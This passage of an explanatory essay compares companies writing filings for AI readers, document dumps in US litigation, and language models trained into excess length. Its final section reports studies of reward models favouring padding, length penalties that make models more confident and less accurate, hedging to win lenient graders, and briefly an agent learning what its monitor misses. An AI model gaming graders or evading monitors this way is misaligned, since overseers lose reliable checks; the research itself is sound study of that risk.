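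Lee and colleagues tested whether missing context had caused the changed decisions by adding some of it back to the MD&A summaries. This restored the original decision in 37 percent of cases, compared with 16 to 19 percent when they added the same number of random or boilerplate facts. Missing context therefore seems to explain part of the problem, but most of the changed decisions did not return to the original.

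Longer summaries didn't solve the problem either. In a smaller test with up to 40 bullet points, decisions still changed much more often than they did on rereading. Two models' summaries of the same document led to different decisions about a quarter of the time, and some models leaned bullish where others leaned bearish. An investor who relies on one model can't see how its slant affects the summary.

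These figures come from small, inexpensive models, and stronger ones may lose less. The study included no human investors, and it used the decision based on the full text as its standard, though that decision may have been wrong.

Lee and colleagues ran one test against actual share returns, inside a commercial forecasting product. They compared forecasts made from the full documents, from ordinary summaries, and from checked summaries, which a program had chosen from several candidates after checking their disagreements against the source. The ordinary summaries produced worse forecasts than the full documents. With the checked summaries, the correlation between forecast and actual returns was 8.3 percent higher than with the full documents. The test covered only one product over three quarters, but it suggests that surplus text can hamper even a program that reads all of it.

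In FutureSearch's *How to Summarize Earnings Releases with AI Without Missing What Matters*, an investor reports a similar weakness in model summaries of S&P 500 earnings releases. Compared with forecasts for the companies, the summaries favoured chief executives' quotes and product launches, which rarely helped the forecasts, and left out duller details that did. At Starbucks, the useful details included a fall in the North American operating margin from 21.0 to 13.3 percent. The investor's remedy was to tell the model exactly what to extract, such as the revenue and margin of every segment, and to have it flag large differences between segments.

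This is one person's judgement, and the article has at least one apparent error. It attributes to Tesla a forecast that excludes Chinese sales of restricted AI chips, which Tesla does not sell. If the pattern is real, a company with a weak segment can put a cheerful quote at the top of its filing and the segment's figures in a table, and the summary may repeat the quote and omit the figures. The company would not need to make the filing any longer. Neither source tested whether companies do this on purpose. A specific question about the segment would defeat the tactic, but an investor has to suspect a problem there before she asks.

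### Avoiding the words that programs count

The best evidence that companies adapt to machine readers involves older, cruder programs that count negative words. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) first estimated each company's machine readership from the SEC's records of who downloaded 10-Ks and quarterly reports from its website. They classed downloads as a machine's if they came from a known web crawler or from an internet address that downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies that day.

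By this count, machine downloads in the week after filing rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, or from 39 to 78 percent of the total. Some of the downloaded files may never have been analysed, so the count is an upper limit on machine reading. But half of the ten biggest downloaders were hedge funds known for computerised trading, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma. The count would be hard to update because the SEC's *EDGAR log file data set* has no records from July 2017 to mid-May 2020, and the later records contain different information.

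Companies whose filings were downloaded more often by machines made them easier for software to process, for instance by formatting tables so that a program could tell the headings from the figures. Downloads by people had no such effect. This adaptation helps readers, but Cao and colleagues also found that companies that used more convoluted language tended to file documents that were harder for software to process. They suggested that awkward formatting could be a technical form of obfuscation, though careless preparation would produce the same pattern.

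Companies also changed the words they used. Until 2011, programs that scored the tone of a filing commonly used a general psychological dictionary from Harvard, which works badly for finance because it counts words like "liability" as negative when they are usually neutral. That year Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and investment firms adopted it. If companies were writing for programs, those with many machine readers should have started to avoid words on the new list but not words on the old one.

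Cao and colleagues found that the use of listed words moved in parallel at companies with many and few machine downloads before 2011, then diverged. A company with roughly six times the machine downloads of another cut its use of listed words by about 0.1 more per 100 words. In a 40,000-word report with the average share of such words, that is an extra cut of about 40 words out of 650. The words that companies avoided most included "restatement", "misstatement" and "declined". Use of the Harvard words did not fall, so managers may have replaced listed words with synonyms.

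The result held when the researchers controlled for restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives, which makes it less likely that companies simply had less bad news to report as the financial crisis receded. It also varied with managers' incentives, which is the usual test for intent. Companies avoided the listed words more when they were about to raise money and less when they were at high risk of lawsuits.

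In 2018, Google released BERT, a language model that can score whole sentences. Companies whose shareholders had more AI expertise then made a similar shift, reducing the share of sentences in their MD&As that BERT would score as negative. Swapping single words is less effective against such a model, so these companies presumably changed more than their vocabulary.

Cao and colleagues studied wording rather than length, but the way these programs calculate tone also gives companies a reason to pad their reports. The tone score is the number of negative words divided by the total number of words, so a report with 650 negative words in 40,000 scores 1.63 percent. Adding 5,000 neutral words lowers the score to 1.44 percent without removing any negative words. That drop is nearly twice the one Cao and colleagues found. Programs don't get tired of reading, but extra length can still distort their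 results if the formula rewards it. It is unknown whether any company has padded a filing for this reason.

Machine reading also favours investors who have the machines. After filings that Cao and colleagues expected many machines to download, trading started sooner, but the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell the shares widened more, a sign of greater information asymmetry. The data end in 2016, before investors could use chatbots to read filings, and cheap language models may since have reduced large funds' advantage over small investors.

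### Writing for chatbots

Companies now get advice on writing for language models. DFIN (2026), a firm that helps companies prepare filings, recommends consistent structure and accurate data tags so that AI summaries don't leave anything out. IR Impact's *How can IROs increase annual report visibility in generative AI?* (2026) describes an academic study in which annual reports published as web pages had more influence on language models than those published as PDFs. It also warns that chatbots may rely on Reddit or Wikipedia instead of the company's own report. An investor who asks a chatbot about a company may get an answer that doesn't draw on its filings, even if they are easy for the model to read.

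Companies use the same models to write. *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure* found a marked increase in AI-like text in the prepared part of earnings calls after OpenAI released GPT-4 in early 2023, but no such increase in managers' answers to questions. The AI-like passages were more positive on average and expressed less uncertainty. Smaller and younger companies used more of them, which may account for some of the difference in tone. But if models also tend to write fewer caveats, a machine-drafted speech could leave some out, and a machine summary could drop more before an investor reads it.

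Some companies seem to have responded to AI readers by disclosing less. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* compared companies before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Those whose investors relied more on AI voluntarily disclosed less after the launch. The study attributes this to the fact that chatbots sometimes make things up. Investors who know this trust good news from a chatbot less, so companies gain less from disclosing it. The invented material also makes a company's silence harder to notice. Investors processed information faster after the launch, but the study found no evidence that the quality of their information improved overall.

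Software that reads filings makes long ones easier to get through, but companies can also write for that software and test drafts on it before release. Cao and colleagues mention reports that investor-relations departments do such testing. A manager with a public chatbot can do it in minutes by summarising the draft, checking whether an awkward caveat appears in the summary, and rewording the draft until it doesn't. Investors can make this harder by asking their own questions and using more than one model. Developers who use monitors to check AI agents face a similar problem if an agent can learn what its monitor fails to detect.

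## Document dumps in US lawsuits

Investors have to work with the filings a company publishes, but a litigant can request documents on particular subjects during discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant material. If her opponent responds with a document dump, a mass of unsorted material that makes the relevant items hard to find, she can complain to a judge who already knows the case.

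### Why discovery invites over-production

Under the federal rules, a litigant can request anything relevant to a claim or defence if the request is proportionate to the case and the material isn't privileged, as confidential legal advice usually is. The opponent must then search its own files. Mondaq's *What a New Rule 34 Ruling May Tell Us About Navigating eDiscovery* covers a dispute over an undisclosed database in which a magistrate judge recently repeated that this duty is long-standing.

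Suppose a company has a million documents, 10,000 of them relevant to a lawsuit, and a lawyer's review costs $1 per document. If the company reviews them all and hands over only the relevant ones, it spends $1 million and its opponent spends $10,000. If it hands over everything unreviewed, it spends almost nothing and its opponent spends $1 million. Dumping saves the company money even if none of the documents is embarrassing, so a dump alone is weak evidence that the company has something to hide.

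A company that dumps documents risks handing over privileged ones by accident. Slaw's *Data Dumps* describes a 2010 case in which Felman Production admitted that nearly 30 percent of its production was irrelevant. Felman had handed over camera manuals, personal photographs and thousands of privileged documents. The judge found its review methods unreasonable and ruled that it had lost the privilege, although a software fault may have caused some of the problems. *Recent Decisions Limit "Usual Course" Production Under Rule 34* (Wharton, Johnson and Betta, 2009) noted that a newer rule of evidence had greatly reduced this risk by protecting parties that disclose privileged material inadvertently, but the Felman ruling shows that the protection has limits.

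### The two options in Rule 34

Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a party to produce documents either as it keeps them in the usual course of business or organised and labelled to match the categories in the request, according to the text in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 34*.

Suppose a customer sues a pump manufacturer over leaks and asks for test results and complaints. The manufacturer can hand over its engineering and customer service files in their original folders, which should give the customer a fair idea of where to look. It can also sort the documents into two sets labelled "tests" and "complaints", but it can't mix both departments' files together in one unlabelled folder.

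The drafters added these options in 1980 to stop parties from deliberately mixing critical documents with others to obscure their significance. But the rule has no intent requirement, so a judge can enforce it without finding that a party meant to hide anything. A party that chooses the usual-course option must also prove that it produced the documents as it ordinarily kept them.

In *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Collins & Aikman Corp* (2009), Judge Shira Scheindlin applied the rule to the SEC. The agency had accused Collins & Aikman and its former chief executive, David Stockman, of accounting fraud. When Stockman sent it 54 requests for documents, the SEC handed over 1.7 million documents, or 10.6 million pages, in 36 databases and suggested that he search them. At a page a minute, someone working 2,000 hours a year would need 88 years to read them all.

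The SEC's lawyers had already sorted documents into about 175 folders, each matching a factual claim in the case. The agency refused to share the folders, arguing that they would reveal its lawyers' thinking. It also argued that it kept the documents in the databases in the usual course of business.

Scheindlin rejected both arguments. The SEC had already revealed its factual claims by filing its complaint, so the folders would reveal little more. The usual-course option relies on businesses keeping their routine records in a usable order, but an investigation isn't routine, and the SEC had kept the documents in large, disorderly databases. She ordered the agency to organise its production by request, using the folders where they contained everything relevant. She wrote that it was "patently inequitable" to make Stockman search ten million pages for documents his opponent had already identified.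 She didn't need to decide whether the SEC had wanted to hide anything.

Documents can be hard to find even when they are indexed. In another 2009 case that Wharton and colleagues describe, a Native American tribe sued the federal government over its management of trust assets. The government had moved the records to an archive, rearranged them and built a searchable index of the boxes. But the index couldn't reliably identify which tribe a document concerned, and similar searches sometimes gave inconsistent results. The court held that the government was now keeping the records in "the usual course of storage" and ordered it to label them to match the tribe's requests.

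### How large a production can be

In *Venture Corporation Ltd. v. Barrett* (2014), Judge Paul Grewal dealt with a much smaller production. Two companies in a patent dispute with the inventor James Barrett had sent him about 41,000 pages on a flash drive and by email, without an index or any indication of whose files they were. The companies hadn't labelled the documents and offered no evidence that they normally kept them in the folders they sent, so they had met neither option.

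Grewal explained that a party can't satisfy the usual-course option just by asserting it has complied. Ideally it should identify the person each document came from, describe the filing system and confirm that the documents are still in their original order. He called document dumps "at best inefficient and at worst a tactic to work over the requesting party", but did not decide which this one was. He gave the companies 21 days to label the documents or supply the missing information about their sources. They didn't have to pay Barrett's legal costs, because Barrett had wrongly insisted that labels were compulsory and had been slow to bring his complaint to court.

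A litigant who asks for too much may get no help. In *Murphy v. Piper* (2018), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, the defendant, the state's commissioner of human services, produced almost 2.6 million pages 38 days before the deadline for questioning witnesses. To read them in time, the plaintiffs would have needed more than 140 people, each reading a page a minute for eight hours every day.

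Judge Becky Thorson refused to penalise the commissioner. The plaintiffs had fought for documents going back to 2009, and they could have asked how many to expect or sought a later deadline. There was no sign that the commissioner had mixed in irrelevant material, and her lawyers had said in a covering letter which requests some of the documents answered. But Thorson did fault the commissioner for giving so little warning.

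The judge reasoned in part that the plaintiffs hadn't identified a single document they needed to ask a witness about. That is hard on overloaded readers, who can't identify what they've missed in documents they haven't read, and the plaintiffs still hadn't reviewed the production when she heard the motion. But they had had the documents for nine weeks, which was long enough to look for an example.

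In *Youngevity International Corp. v. Smith* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California ruled that broad requests did not excuse Youngevity's document dump. Youngevity, which sells nutrition products, had sued a competitor, Wakaya, and sent it about 4.2 million pages without reviewing any of them. The pages included parcel-tracking emails and a reminder to clean out the office refrigerator. The companies had agreed to exchange "hit lists" showing how many documents each search term found, so that they could drop terms that found too many. Wakaya sent its list, but Youngevity never did and produced every document that contained any of the terms.

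Judge Jill Burkhardt agreed that Wakaya's requests were very broad, but held that a document doesn't match a request merely because it contains a search term. Youngevity had also marked every page for the opposing lawyers' eyes only, a label the companies had agreed to reserve for their most sensitive information. This would have kept Wakaya's lawyers from asking colleagues who knew the business to help them read the pages. The 4.2 million pages left out another 700,000 relevant documents because of what Youngevity called a technical error.

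### What judges need to find about motive

A judge can often help the party that has to read the documents without deciding why the other side sent so many. Proof of motive matters more when a party seeks a penalty, as the legal standards in the Minnesota and California rulings show.

| What the judge can order | What the judge has to find |
|---|---|
| Organise or label the documents | The production did not comply with Rule 34 |
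| Pay the opponent's costs of obtaining that order | The failure was not substantially justified, and payment would be fair |
| Penalties for disobedience, such as excluding evidence | The party disobeyed a court order |
| Penalties under the court's general power to deal with abuse | Usually bad faith |

Lawyers must also certify that their responses have no improper purpose, such as needlessly driving up the cost of the case. Wakaya accused Youngevity of violating this rule, but Burkhardt rejected the claim because the two sides had filed more than 1,600 pages about their dispute without including the certificate.

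The most severe penalty for a document dump is losing the case. Robert Stooksbury sued Michael Ross and a group of property companies under a federal racketeering law. The defendants sent him about 40,000 pages, which lacked important financial information and had no reference numbers. Stooksbury had to hire someone to find out what was in them. In June 2011 a magistrate judge gave the defendants a month to answer his requests properly and to identify by number the documents that answered each one, but they failed to do so.

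In *Stooksbury v. Ross*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee considered whether the defendants had wilfully disobeyed a June order. Ross had sworn in August that he had searched the office thoroughly for documents, and that there were too many for him to know what each box contained. In October he swore that his lawyer had never told him about the order. The lawyer said he had told his clients about it repeatedly. The court decided that Ross had contradicted himself, and that he was responsible for his lawyer's failures anyway.

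The court first ordered the defendants to pay costs and gave them ten more days, with a warning. They responded with boilerplate objections and still did not produce basic accounting records, so the court entered a default judgment against them. An appeals court upheld the judgment in 2013, as eDiscovery Daily's *Default Judgment Sanction Upheld on Appeal* reports. The judges had inferred bad faith from the defendants' conduct after the dump, when they disobeyed orders without explanation. When Ross asked the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee to lift the judgment, the court applied a test under which either an intent to thwart the proceedings or reckless disregard for them counts against a party. The dump was only one of several reasons for the judgment, so the case doesn't show that a party would lose over a dump alone.

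The number of pages a party produces does not reliably predict whether it will be penalised. In *Flynn v. Love*, a 2023 case described by JD Supra, a man representing himself offered his opponents 30 boxes of documents in a storage shed but did not tell them where the shed was. After the judge told him to organise the documents, he sent a single PDF of 2,625 pages, and she ordered him to pay his opponents' legal fees. Minnesota's commissioner produced about a thousand times as many pages and was not penalised.

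### Technology-assisted review

A well-organised production may still be too large for people to read. According to a Slaw column, even search experts find only 20 to 22 percent of the relevant data on a first pass, whatever method they use, though the column doesn't name the studies behind this figure.

In technology-assisted review, lawyers first mark a set of documents as relevant or irrelevant. A program called a classifier learns from these examples which words and other features distinguish the two groups, then ranks the remaining documents by how likely they are to be relevant. Reviewers read from the top of the ranking until few of the documents they reach are relevant, and leave the rest unread.

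Suppose reviewers read the top 50,000 of a million documents and find 8,000 relevant ones. To estimate how many they missed, they draw a random sample of 1,500 from the 950,000 documents they set aside, and find that three are relevant:

Missed documents = 950,000 × 3/1,500 = 1,900

Recall is the share of all the relevant documents that the review found:

Recall = 8,000 / (8,000 + 1,900) = 81 percent

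By this estimate, about 1 percent of all the documents are relevant, so 50,000 documents chosen at random would have contained only about 500 relevant ones.

An estimate based on three documents is imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 390 to 5,500, so recall could be anywhere from 59 to 95 percent. If the reviewers sampled 15,000 documents and found 30 relevant ones, estimated recall would still be 81 percent, but the range would narrow to about 75 to 86 percent.

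Recall also gives every relevant document equal weight. If the most damaging email in the case is among the 950,000, a sample of 1,500 has about a 1 in 630 chance of including it. Sampling can detect a search that misses many relevant documents, but it is unlikely to find a single document that an opponent has hidden.

Recall, the share of relevant documents that a party hands over, cannot identify a dump on its own. A party that hands over all one million of its documents, of which about 10,000 are relevant, has a recall of 100 percent. A judge also needs to know the precision, the share of the documents handed over that are relevant, which here would be about 1 percent.

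Judges can order a party to review a sample of the documents it hasn't read. In *Updateme Inc. v. Axel Springer SE et al*, Judge Laurel Beeler gave the defendants a week to review a random 10 percent of a set of unreviewed documents, hand over the relevant ones and report how common they were. Such checks matter because a search can miss a lot. In a case involving Walgreens, a court-ordered process to correct the plaintiffs' document search had found another 77,003 relevant documents by the time it ended in February 2025, according to the lawyers Boehning and Toal.

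Courts have differed on whether to make parties use the technology. CloudNine, which sells discovery software, mentions a case against Los Angeles in which the court ordered use of the technology after long disputes over discovery, and a 2016 case against New York City in which the judge declined to order it.

### Generative AI

Lawyers can now describe a request in ordinary language and have a language model read each document, decide whether it fits and give a reason, without first training a classifier on examples. In January 2026, Doug Austin of eDiscovery Today publicised a webinar on using generative AI to assign documents to categories, which is much the same work that Rule 34's labelling option calls for. If a model could label documents for two cents each, the SEC could have labelled all 1.7 million in the Collins & Aikman case for $34,000. Producers would then find it harder to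 argue that labelling is too expensive, though someone would still have to check a sample of the labels.

A party that receives a document dump could search it with the same software, but may not get permission. In March 2026, Austin reported that a court had denied access to open AI tools for reviewing discovery material.

As search tools improve, parties producing documents may argue that a dump no longer harms anyone. The SEC made a similar argument in 2009, when it told Stockman that he could search the databases himself. Scheindlin rejected it partly because such searches were known to be inaccurate. Better software weakens that reason, but not her point that the SEC had already identified the documents he wanted. Courts still enforce Rule 34. Sidley's *Notable Cases and Events in eDiscovery* (2025) includes a Vermont order that made defendants organise their production as the rule requires.

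### Making the producer pay

A party usually knows its own files and can find things in them more cheaply than its opponent can. Burkhardt's order in the Youngevity case made use of this. eDiscovery Daily's *Court Orders Plaintiff to Reproduce ESI and Produce Search Term List* reports that she gave Youngevity a choice. It could supply the hit list, discuss the results with Wakaya and then screen the documents properly, or it could hand over the 700,000 missing documents and pay for Wakaya's technology-assisted review.

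Under either option, Youngevity would bear much of the cost of separating relevant from irrelevant documents. If a judge made the company in the million-document example pay in this way, it would lose most of its $1 million saving. An order like Burkhardt's makes a company pay for each irrelevant document it produces, whereas the sellers in Persson's model can add irrelevant cues at almost no cost.

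Investors in public companies mostly lack this remedy. A court can apply the buried facts doctrine to a badly placed disclosure, but investors generally pay for their own search. The remedy would also be harder to apply to filings, because a company doesn't know what each investor is looking for, whereas Stockman had sent the SEC 54 specific requests.

Even in lawsuits, the party producing documents doesn't always pay for sorting them. It can comply with Rule 34 by handing over files in their original folders, which the opponent then has to sort through. Wharton and colleagues, whose law firm advises companies, call this a cost-saving measure. They suggest that companies adopt routine procedures even for unusual work, such as internal investigations, so that they can still produce documents this way.

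If the producer labels the documents instead, it could leave a damaging memo out of the category where its opponent will look. A judge can make this riskier for the producer by ordering a check on a random sample of the documents left out of that category, preferably by someone other than the producer. In the Axel Springer case, the defendants checked their own documents.

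## Language models that are rewarded for longer answers

Unlike a company that chooses to hand over a million unsorted documents, a language model can write too much without anyone intending it, because the scores that developers use in training can inadvertently favor longer answers. Before treating a long AI answer as a sign of concealment, an overseer needs to know how long answers tend to be after ordinary training.

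### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Developers start with comparisons. People or a model judge look at two answers to the same question and pick the better one. From many such choices, a reward model learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores matches how often one answer beats the other:

Chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Suppose people pick the longer of two equally good answers 55 percent of the time, perhaps because it looks more thorough. A reward model that matches their choices has to score the longer answer 0.2 higher.

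The developers then train the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard result that a score advantage of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds are multiplied by 7.4, so a model that wrote the long and short answers equally often before training writes the long one 88 percent of the time afterwards, although people only slightly preferred it.

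More data doesn't easily fix this, because length is often a fair sign of quality. A complete answer to a hard question takes more words than a partial one, and the comparisons alone may not show when length stops being a useful sign.

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early evidence. In 2023, Shen and colleagues found that ordinary reward models learned to score longer answers higher even when the extra text didn't help, and Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to favour longer answers when judging responses. Chiang and Lee (2024) tested trained models on arithmetic questions that already contained the answers. The models still wrote long calculations, often introducing errors, and GPT-4 as a judge tended to rate the long answer higher even when it was wrong and the short one was right.

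### Testing judges with filler

Newer judges vary much more. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) ran two tests on five models from 2024 and 2025. In the first, a program padded short answers with filler that added no facts, increasing their average length from 64 words to 178, and each judge compared the two versions of 50 answers. The padding score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie and score zero.

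In the second test, Soumik shortened 25 thorough answers from an average of 485 words to 182, so that the longer version of each was better.

| Judge | Padding score, simple prompt | Padding score, detailed prompt | Chose the complete answer over the cut one, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
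| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the simple prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models rewarded filler, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude leaned towards the concise version. All five recognised completeness, so a judge can reject padding without penalising useful detail.

The detailed prompt told the judges to reason step by step and rate each answer on five criteria, and they judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. On a separate benchmark, this raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts from 58.0 to 69.5 percent. But it also moved four of the five judges, including Claude, towards the padded answers. One of the five criteria was completeness, which may have led judges to credit filler as extra coverage. A developer who checked only agreement with people would have adopted the detailed prompt without noticing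 the shift towards padded answers.

The test used only 50 pairs, and Claude's score of −0.12 comes from a difference of six pairs, which could be chance. In 16 of the pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik scored the judges by actual length, so in those pairs a judge that preferred the longer answer was choosing the original, not filler.

Formatting influenced most of these judges more than length did. When shown the same content with and without headings and bullet points, four of the five chose the formatted version in 73 to 97 percent of 30 pairs, while two human readers chose it 57 percent of the time. A writer may therefore be able to impress such a judge without adding words.

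### Comparing chatbots as if their answers were equally long

Judges with a length bias distort rankings of chatbots, since a chatbot can climb by writing more. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues proposed a correction called the length-controlled win rate. In simplified form, they fit a regression to the judge's choices:

Log-odds of winning = quality gap + b × extra length

They then calculate how often the chatbot would win if the extra length were zero.

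Suppose a new chatbot's answers are as long as its rival's on half of the questions and 200 words longer on the other half. The judge prefers the new chatbot 50 percent of the time on the first half and 69 percent on the second, so its raw win rate is 59.5 percent. The log-odds of a win are 0 on the first half and 0.8 on the second. The regression attributes this difference to length, at 0.4 per hundred words. It therefore predicts a 50 percent win rate at equal length, which means the new chatbot is no better than its rival.

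According to Borisov and colleagues, the correction made a widely used ranking harder to manipulate with long answers. It also brought the ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers.

But the extra 200 words may have contained something useful. Hu and colleagues (2024) argued that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. If so, the correction removes some credit that the chatbot deserved. Borisov and colleagues mention Hu and colleagues' alternative, which compares answers of matching length. The correction changes only the ranking, so a chatbot that pads its answers will keep doing so unless its developers also change its training.

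### Reward models that penalise long answers

Developers have also tried to remove length bias from reward models, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words and a verbose rewrite of the correct answer of about 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is the short version or the verbose one.

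| Reward model | Picks short correct answer over wrong one | Picks long correct answer over wrong one | Same, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, shows the usual bias towards longer answers. It does no better than chance when the answers are about equally long, so its 83.7 percent reflects a preference for length rather than skill at maths. The other four penalise verbosity, after their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for it. AllenAI's model scores a wrong answer above a long correct one 44 percent of the time. A language model trained on such scores might learn to leave out the working that an overseer needs to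 check its answer.

The corrected figures come from an operation on the reward model's internal state. Before scoring an answer, a reward model represents it as a long list of numbers. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for verbose correct answers and for concise ones, then took the difference between the two averages as the "length direction". They removed the part of each list that lay along it:

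New list = old list − (p · old list) × p

Here p is the length direction, scaled to have a magnitude of one, and the dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results.

In an invented example with two numbers instead of thousands, p is (0.6, 0.8), and the model represents a concise answer as (2, 1) and its padded version as (5, 5). For the concise answer, p · (2, 1) is 2, and subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6). For the padded answer, p · (5, 5) is 7, and subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) also leaves (0.8, −0.6), so the reward model must now give both answers the same score.

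The operation can correct a bias in either direction. For most of the models, it hardly affected accuracy on the short answers. It worked least well on Skywork-Llama, where the improvement was not statistically significant. On a broader benchmark, the five models' average accuracy fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. Correcting the bias made little difference when the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to new maths problems, raising the share of correct picks from 62.1 to 62.8 percent.

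A maths test can't show how length affects these models' scores in general. On the broader benchmark, Skywork-Llama's scores still tended to rise with length, perhaps because the longer answers there were often better.

### Excess length in chatbots

Borisov and colleagues measured how much longer chatbots' answers are than necessary when a short answer is enough. Their benchmark, YapBench, contains 304 prompts of three kinds: unclear messages such as a row of emoticons, factual questions such as "Who wrote 1984?", and requests for a single line of code. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest sufficient answer, then counted how many more characters each of 76 chatbots used. A chatbot's overall score is the average of three medians, one for its excess characters on each kind of prompt.

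| Model | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One line of code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 218 | 51 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 273 | 9 | 21 | 101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 196 | 1,033 | 540 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the most concise of the 76 models. Newer models tended to write more, but release date accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation among the 57 models with known dates. GPT-5 was almost as brief as possible on factual questions but wrote at length when the request was unclear. Given only the number 42, Gemini 3 Flash replied with the atomic number of molybdenum, Jackie Robinson's jersey number and the angle of a rainbow.

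YapBench measures habitual wordiness rather than concealment, since a chatbot has nothing to hide when someone asks for the largest planet. It doesn't identify the cause, though training that rewarded thorough-looking answers would explain the habit. The extra text can still burden an overseer. If 1,000 answers were each 540 characters longer than needed, the excess would total about 90,000 words, or six hours of reading at 250 words a minute.

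### Writing more when uncertain

Models also write more when they are less likely to be right. Zhang and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Borisov and colleagues, found that models often used more words than necessary even when told to be concise. GPT-4 did so about half the time on some tasks. The verbose answers were often less accurate, and models were more verbose when they showed signs of uncertainty such as high perplexity, meaning they gave low probabilities to the words they were writing.

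This resembles the longer annual reports of companies with losses, and it has a similar innocent explanation. A model that can't determine whether a treaty dates from 1871 or 1873 may need an extra sentence to express that uncertainty.

A less innocent explanation is that hedging improves the model's score. If the model assigns a 40 percent probability to 1871 and 30 percent to 1873, mentioning both raises the chance that the answer includes the right year from 40 to 70 percent. A careless grader might give credit for an answer that includes both, and training would then reinforce the longer answer. The correlation that Zhang and colleagues found doesn't show which explanation is right.

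Researchers can measure a language model's uncertainty more directly than a manager's. They can't look up how worried a manager was when she wrote a company filing, but they can often read a model's probabilities and ask it the same question many times. This lets them check whether the extra words in a longer answer describe the model's uncertainty or just add length.

For an overseer, unusual length may be a useful warning that an answer needs checking. Shortening every answer could take that warning away.

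### When a length penalty moves the problem

A developer can discourage length directly by charging for it during training:

Training score = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

A token is a word or part of a word, and λ sets the penalty for using tokens. Lamparth and colleagues tried this on a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, with Skywork-Llama as the reward model. They trained the language model four times each with λ set to 0, 4 and 8.

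| | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The third row gives the probability that the model stated more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 would mean that stated confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The penalty shortened answers by a sixth, as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less often right, and made its confidence less informative. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. Scores on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who relied on that test would have seen only shorter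 answers.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When a developer blocks one easy way to score well, training pushes the model towards another, much as companies apparently turned to synonyms for words that programs counted as negative. A model that is no longer rewarded for length is likely to sound more confident instead, because words of doubt make an answer longer and reward models already tend to score them lower. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

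Penalising length could also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, presumably because disagreement needs more explaining. However, the length penalty didn't significantly increase flattery in the training experiment.

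The experiment is weaker evidence of substitution than the name suggests. It used one small language model and one reward model, which already scored verbose answers lower in the maths test by Fein and colleagues. The length bias that the penalty was meant to correct may therefore have been weak to begin with. Confidence also rose by only four points, and the loss of useful text could by itself have lowered accuracy. The experiment does show that a penalty can make answers shorter and worse without the harm showing up on one common test.

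A mathematical result in the same paper shows why developers can miss such failures. They usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, but training produces answers that aren't in the collection. Lamparth and colleagues constructed four starting models that match on every possible score on the fixed collection. After training with the corrected reward, the first model improves without a change in another bias. The second improves but another bias changes, the third fails to improve and another bias changes, and the fourth gets worse. Knowing the true quality of every answer in the collection wouldn't help developers tell the four models apart.

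They found a practical example in an earlier correction by Huang and colleagues. The correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all the answers in a benchmark. Among answers to the same question, however, the four best reward models ended up favouring shorter ones, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. The second result is the relevant one because training compares answers to the same question.

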